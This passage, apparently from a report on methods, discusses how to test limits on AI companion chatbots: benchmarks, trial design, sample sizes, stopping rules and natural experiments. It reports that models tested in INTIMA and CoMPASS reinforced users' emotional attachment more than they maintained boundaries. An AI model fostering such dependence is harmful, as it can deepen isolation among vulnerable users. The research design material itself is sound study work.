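In a scripted audit, testers send a chatbot prepared messages and score its replies. A benchmark is a standard set of messages and scoring rules that anyone can reuse. For example, *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) used 368 messages covering 31 behaviours, such as declaring love or preferring the AI to people. A language model then judged how far each reply reinforced companionship or maintained boundaries. The four models tested all reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries.

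Testing how a chatbot responds as a bond develops takes a whole conversation rather than single messages. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had a language model play four users, one of them a recently widowed retiree. All four became steadily more attached over up to 12 exchanges. By the paper's main measure, six of the eight models tested reinforced the attachment more when these users pressed for it in every way than in ordinary conversation.

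Models also respond differently to equally personal messages depending on what came earlier in the conversation. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found that how much a user had already confided affected whether models accepted or challenged the user's view of a situation. Some of the difference remained several messages after the user returned to small talk. A developer should therefore test its limit after long, intimate conversations as well as at the start.

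These scores are better for ranking models than for measuring a change in one of them. Singh and colleagues used two language models as judges, and both ranked the eight chatbots in almost the same order. But their results differed on 10 of 24 planned comparisons within a single chatbot, and in seven of those the effects went in opposite directions. Testing a limit is also a comparison within one chatbot, so the developer should have people rate a sample of the replies.

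More basically, benchmarks assume a view of what a good reply is. In one *INTIMA* example, a user struggling with anxiety and depression calls the conversations a lifesaver. One model suggested seeing a mental health professional, which counts as maintaining a boundary, while another reassured the user that their feelings were valid. An isolated person might need both, so a companion could score perfectly on boundaries and still leave its users lonelier.

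*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) measures the quality of support instead. Its simulated users confide more only if the chatbot earns their trust, and judges score ten skills, such as challenging someone gently or tolerating uncertainty. Three models built for role-play scored near the bottom of the 28 tested, so a companion can be immersive without being supportive. A developer could run both kinds of benchmark and look for a version of its chatbot that encourages less attachment but supports people just as well.

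A version that passes both tests may still not help anyone. Liu and colleagues excluded acute crises and warn that "a high score is no safety warrant". *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026) included conversations with real participants but did not measure dependence in long-term use. Benchmarks have the same gap as the audit of crisis referrals, which recorded what chatbots wrote but not whether anyone sought help.

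### Recruiting isolated and distressed people

Online panels include few people who see almost nobody. Researchers can find more of them through home-care services, bereavement groups, doctors and libraries. They should offer to enrol people by phone, and they should measure isolation and distress separately.

Researchers should take these measurements before assigning anyone to a group. Otherwise, someone disappointed with their assignment might report feeling lonelier, and the researchers could misclassify them. In their Replika trial, Guingrich and Graziano recorded loneliness before participants knew whether they would chat or play word games.

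Excluding everyone with suicidal thoughts would make a trial safer to run, but researchers would learn nothing about some of the people a limit affects most. It would be better to include them, with the same crisis protections in every group, a clinician on call, and the right to withdraw without losing pay. Kirk and colleagues also gave participants a button in every conversation for reporting harm. Before people who already have a companion agree to take part, researchers must tell them that it may change.

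### Comparisons for new and existing users

| The limited companion compared with | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The unrestricted companion | Does the limit itself help or harm? |
| No companion | Is a limited companion better than none? |
| Human contact, such as a weekly call from a volunteer | Would paying for human company do more good? |

Judging the limit requires comparing the limited companion with the original, because the limited version might help users more than having no companion and still be worse than the original. Existing users should go without a companion only temporarily and with their consent, since losing one can cause grief.

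New and existing users need separate trials, or at least separate results. People who already have a companion count as existing users even when they try a different one. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues had 110 companion users talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their view of the chatbot moved closer to their view of their own companion. Researchers should therefore ask about earlier companions before counting anyone as new.

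How long someone has used AI may also change the result. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, while daily hours of use made no difference. They balanced the two groups on account age and daily hours of use before the trial began, which is worth copying.

Researchers also need to measure habits in every group. De Freitas reports that in a follow-up four weeks after the Replika trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. Without that comparison, researchers could easily have mistaken a habit among Replika users for a danger specific to AI.

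### How many people a trial needs

The usual formula for comparing two equal groups is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD takes 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01, or 1,568 people per group, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many.

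That is enough to detect the average effect. But if 15% of users are isolated, a group of 1,568 would include only about 235 of them, and the trial would have roughly a one in five chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD among them. The table shows what a trial would need to have a better chance.

| What the trial should detect | Calculation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.1 SD effect, recruiting only isolated people | 1,568 | 1,568 |
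| A 0.1 SD effect on isolated people in an ordinary sample | 1,568 ÷ 0.15 | About 10,450 |
| A 0.1 SD difference between the effect on isolated people and on everyone else | 1,568 ÷ (0.15 × 0.85) | About 12,300 |
| The same difference, with isolated people making up half the sample | 1,568 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) | About 6,270 |

The third row needs more people than the second because the difference between two effects includes the uncertainty in both. Researchers sometimes skip this comparison and report that a limit had a significant effect on one group but not on the other. That doesn't show that the effects differ, because the second group may have been too small.

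Specifically recruiting isolated people saves a lot of work. Finding 3,136 of them for two groups would still require screening about 20,900 people, but most would only answer six questions instead of taking part for months.

A trial needs to report results for isolated users separately because a small gain for the 85% of users who have company can cancel out a larger loss for the 15% who don't, leaving an average effect of zero. A bigger trial that reported only the average would estimate it more precisely but still miss the loss.

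Researchers have good reason to expect a limit to affect some groups of users differently from others. Sahandi and Banks conclude from earlier studies that the benefits of companions can reverse with heavy, dependent use, particularly among people who lack human support. Researchers should still name the subgroups before testing, because if they test twenty unrelated ones at the 5% threshold, they should expect about one false positive.

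Adjusting for how lonely people were before the trial can reduce some of these sample sizes. If loneliness before the trial has a correlation of 0.7 with loneliness afterwards, the adjustment cuts the required sample by about half. Trials also need to recruit extra people to allow for dropout. To finish with 1,568 people per group, a trial that loses 20% of its participants must start with 1,960 per group, and one that loses 63%, as the year-long Character.AI study did, must start with about 4,200.

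Researchers should not choose a sample size based on an optimistic guess about the effect size. Zhao and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD, but found one of 0.10 SD. Repeated surveys helped them detect it, but a trial of similar size would be unlikely to show whether isolated people responded differently from others.

### Following people who leave

A trial should run for at least six months, with checks after one, three and six months. The first check would detect immediate grief, and the later ones would show whether people had recovered, found company or become more withdrawn. Some effects take time to appear. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had given up AI for two weeks felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the comparison group, but this difference appeared only in the survey two weeks after the ban ended.

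Researchers must keep surveying people who delete the app. Zhang and colleagues' follow-up of 439 people included 108 who had stopped using Character.AI. The odds that someone was still using it roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in how intensely they had used it earlier, so a survey of remaining users would have overrepresented heavy users. The researchers also corrected statistically for people who never returned for the follow-up, but such corrections rest on assumptions about people nobody reached. Collecting phone numbers and postal addresses at the start, so that researchers can contact people who leave, is more reliable.

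The main analysis should compare everyone in their randomly assigned groups, including people who quit or moved to another app. If a third of the users whose companion stopped saying "I love you" switched to a rival that says it constantly, excluding them would make the limit look better than it is, because their switching is one of its effects. Researchers could measure how often this happens by asking participants each month about other apps they use.

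### When to stop a trial

Researchers should agree on a stopping rule before the trial starts and let an independent committee that can see each group's results decide whether to stop. For example, the committee might pause the trial if isolated people using the limited companion are at least 0.2 SD lonelier than those using the original and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It should review every suicide attempt immediately, without waiting for a statistical pattern.

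Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a limit has no effect and the committee tests for one five times at even intervals, using a 5% threshold each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. The committee can lower this chance by using a stricter threshold at each check. But it should require less evidence to stop for harm than to declare a benefit, because a mistaken pause is usually less serious than months of avoidable distress.

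The rule also has to cover individual participants and set out what happens after it is triggered. A clinician should contact anyone whose depression worsens sharply, and that person should be able to have their old companion back even if the trial continues. Stopping the whole trial changes people's companions again, so the developer needs to keep the original version working and tell users before it returns. The committee must also monitor the group with the unrestricted companion, since that version may be the harmful one.

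### Staggered rollouts and legal deadlines

A company can test the limit during an ordinary release by introducing it in stages. It might apply the limit to a randomly chosen third of accounts in January, another third in March and the rest in May. Until March, researchers can compare the first third with all other accounts. From March to May, they can compare the first two thirds with the last. This is a randomised trial because the order is random. If the company introduces the limit country by country instead, the release is a natural experiment, in which researchers compare groups that were not assigned at random.

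Staggering the limit has two drawbacks. Once it applies to every account, no unrestricted group remains for comparison, so researchers could measure only four months of effects on this schedule. Users also talk to each other, so those the limit hasn't reached may start to grieve early, which would make it look less harmful than it is.

Researchers can also use a legal deadline to estimate a limit's effect. From 1 January 2027, New York will require companies to give the restricted version to anyone whose age they have not checked. Researchers could survey isolated adults there and in a state without such a law, before and after that date. If average loneliness rose from 50 to 53 points in New York and from 49 to 50 in the other state, the estimated effect of the law would be an increase of 2 points, the difference between the two changes (3 − 1).

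This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that loneliness would have changed equally in both states without the law. Several surveys before the deadline would help researchers check this assumption. Oregon and Washington are poor comparisons because their own laws start on the same day. Researchers should also include adults who verify their age, since adults who refuse may differ from them in other ways. The comparison no longer works if companies restrict unverified users across the whole country.

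Researchers could also use companies' cut-off dates to test a limit. After Replika removed erotic role-play, only people who had joined before 1 February 2023 could get it back. People who joined just before that date were probably similar to those who joined just after, so comparing the two groups could show what restoring the feature did. But both groups had only recently started using their companions, so the comparison would reveal little about long relationships.

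Outsiders can't make that comparison without account records. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used quasi-experiments based on social media, but isolated users who never post would be missing from such data. Companies would need to share:

- when each account received the limit, and any other changes made around that time
- how long and at what hours people used the companion, for months before and after
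- when people cancelled, deleted their companion or came back
- which crisis referrals the companion made, and whether people opened them
- a way for independent researchers to invite current and former users to take part in surveys

Usage records matter because people misjudge how much they use AI. After the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the two-week group reported using AI much less than the comparison group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no clear difference.

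Researchers can do most of this work without reading conversations. They would need users' consent to link survey answers to account records, and companies should remove names before sharing anything. When a study needs the text, researchers could follow Nguyen and colleagues, who used open models on their own computers to analyse donated chats, so no outside AI company received them.
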